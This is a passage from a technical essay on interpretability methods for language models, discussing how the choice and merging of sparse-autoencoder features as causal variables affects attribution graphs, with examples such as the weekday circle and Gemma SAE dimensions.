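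The sizes of the arrows depend on which readouts remain in the graph. For the same output, r₁ − 2r₂, the coefficient on r₁ is 1 if the graph contains r₁ and r₂. If it contains r₁ and r₃, the output equals 3r₁ + 2r₃, and the coefficient is 3. Both coefficients are correct, and they match two rows of the table. The first is the effect of r₁ when r₂ stays fixed, and the second is its effect when r₃ stays fixed. Researchers therefore can't compare the arrows in two graphs without knowing what else each graph contains.

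Removing too many variables leads to the mistake Friend describes. Suppose the graph contains only r₁, and the network's output depends on r₂ alone. Adding w₁ changes r₂ by −½, so anyone using the graph would attribute the resulting change in output to feature 1.

In a large dictionary, the main drawback is a loss of interpretability. Nearly all of the 65,536 features of the Gemma SAE would become weighted sums of at most 2,304 others, and penalizing overlap between features does not raise that limit. A feature with a clear meaning, such as mentioning a dog, might appear only as a combination of thousands of unrelated ones. Perpendicular directions or the neurons themselves would also give a valid set of variables, but each of these usually helps represent many concepts, which is why researchers began using dictionaries.

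This option works much better for a narrow question. A researcher studying three attributes in one kind of sentence needs only a few linearly independent directions and can leave the rest of the dictionary out of the graph. The results then hold for a specified way of treating the omitted features, such as keeping their total contribution at its original value.

### Merging features into one variable

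Properties that exclude each other often make more sense as values of a single variable. If "names Monday" and "names Tuesday" are separate yes/no variables of one token, they fail independent fixability. A single variable for the day the token names, with seven values and perhaps an eighth for "none", avoids this problem because setting it to Tuesday automatically removes Monday.

If at most one of the three features is ever present, and always at full strength, they too can form a single variable with the values "none", "1", "2" and "3". The corresponding activations are the zero vector, w₁, w₂ and w₃, which are all different. However, the variable has no value for features 1 and 2 together. This is harmless if their meanings exclude each other, but it leaves out a real possibility if they can occur together but never did in the researcher's sample.

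In the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found, the merged variable could be the position on the circle. Beckers and colleagues use Cartesian and polar coordinates as another example of constrained variables. An instruction to increase a point's horizontal coordinate is ambiguous, because the point could slide sideways, move along the line from the centre, or rotate, whereas an instruction to change its angle while keeping its distance from the centre has only one meaning. If the variable is position on the circle, replacing Monday's point with Tuesday's is likewise roughly a change in one variable, although the readouts for all seven days change with it.

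The angle can also take values between the named days, so it can represent phrases such as "very late on Monday". It can't represent the centre of the circle, where no angle is defined, or a mixture of two days that the network treats differently from the day between them. Adding the distance from the centre as a second variable covers more cases. Using the whole position in the plane covers them all, but loses the simple description in terms of days.

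Researchers can test whether a merged variable leaves out something important. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing several variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. For the circle, the equivalent test is to move the activation towards or away from the centre at a constant angle. If the model's answers change, the angle alone does not determine them. For a group of latents, researchers can produce the same total with different individual values and compare the outputs.

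Beckers and Halpern also describe a case, from the work of Rubenstein and colleagues, where merging works. One group of variables influences another linearly, and the simplified model contains only the average of each group. The averages predict each other correctly if every variable in the first group has the same total effect on the second. Latents with similar labels may not meet this condition, so a shared label alone doesn't justify merging them.

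Merging can always satisfy Woodward's condition if it goes far enough. A single variable whose value is the layer's entire activation meets it trivially, but a graph of such variables shows only that one layer influences the next. A graph is useful only if its groups are small, and these groups still have to fit in the available dimensions. If each group is a circle that needs its own plane, 2,304 dimensions have room for at most 1,152 groups whose positions an experimenter can set independently. Merging the days, months and other families of related features reduces the number of variables, but if the remaining groups together need more than m dimensions, they are in superposition with one another and their values can't all be set independently.
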